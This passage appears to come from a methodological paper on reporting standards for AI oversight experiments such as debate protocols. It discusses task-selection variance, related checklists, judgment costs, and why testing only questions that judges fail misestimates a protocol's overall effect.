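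Chen and colleagues also point out that keeping the same 150 tasks in every run hides how much the score depends on which tasks were chosen. For a model with 82% accuracy, the choice of tasks alone adds a standard error of about three points, while the average score varied by about one point or less between identical runs. A paper that reported only the variation between runs would greatly understate how much its score might change on new questions.

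Other proposals address some of the remaining gaps. As Chen and colleagues describe them, Evan Miller's 2024 proposal covers error bars, comparisons of models on the same questions, and planning an evaluation in advance. OLMES, a 2025 standard, covers details that make scores hard to compare, such as prompt formatting and worked examples. Zhuang and colleagues propose that experimenters state beforehand the smallest difference their test could detect. In medicine, STARD-AI, a 2025 extension of STARD, covers AI systems that make diagnoses.

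An oversight experiment can use most of these alongside the nine items. Error bars and standard prompts make the result on a given set of questions more reliable. Readers also need the nine items to learn how the questions were selected and how a judge could score well on them without real oversight.

### Cost, small samples and easy questions

Most of the nine items need only a sentence or a number that the experimenter already has. Only the new judgments and the checks of the answer key require more. Researchers may still object that reporting all nine is too much work, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* notes that the length of STARD-AI may discourage people from using it.

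In the worked plan, the 50 passed questions require 100 judgments, which would cost £454 at the £4.54 per judgment that Recchia and colleagues paid. The filter costs ten times as much, because it takes 1,000 judgments to find the 300 questions the judge fails. An experimenter who uses human judges and wants to measure the whole pool would do better to skip the filter. The plan uses 1,400 judgments in total, and spending them on 700 random questions, each judged once with the protocol and once without, would reduce the standard error of the pool's average from 5.3 points to 2.2. Filtering saves money only when the judgments it needs are cheap, as they are with models, or already exist.

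A small random sample is useful even if it gives a wide interval, because without it the experimenter has no data on most of the pool. If the experimenter in the worked plan had tested only failed questions, the effect on the passed ones could have been anything from −87 points, if the protocol made judges get them all wrong, to +13, if it made them get them all right. Even taking the +20 for failed questions as exact, the effect on the whole pool could have been anywhere from −55 to +15 points. Testing fifty passed questions narrows that range to between −7 and +14. If four similar experiments each tested 50 passed questions and published those results separately, combining them would halve the standard error for that group.

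The most serious objection is that only hard questions matter, since nobody needs a debate about a question they can answer alone. This objection holds only for filters that an overseer could apply without the answer key. Some medical researchers make a similar point when they prefer "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias", because an estimate from severe cases is correct for severe cases.

An overseer who can't tell in advance which questions a judge will fail will also use the protocol on some that the judge would have got right. In the worked plan, using it on all 1,000 questions gains 60 right answers among the 300 failed questions and loses 28 among the 700 passed ones, for a net gain of 32. Suppose the overseer instead uses it only when the judge is unsure, and this selects 200 of the failed questions and 100 of the passed ones. If its effects stay the same within each group, the protocol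 gains 40 right answers and loses 4, for a net gain of 36 from 300 debates instead of 1,000. Without results on the passed questions, the experimenter could not have known that using the protocol less often would work better.
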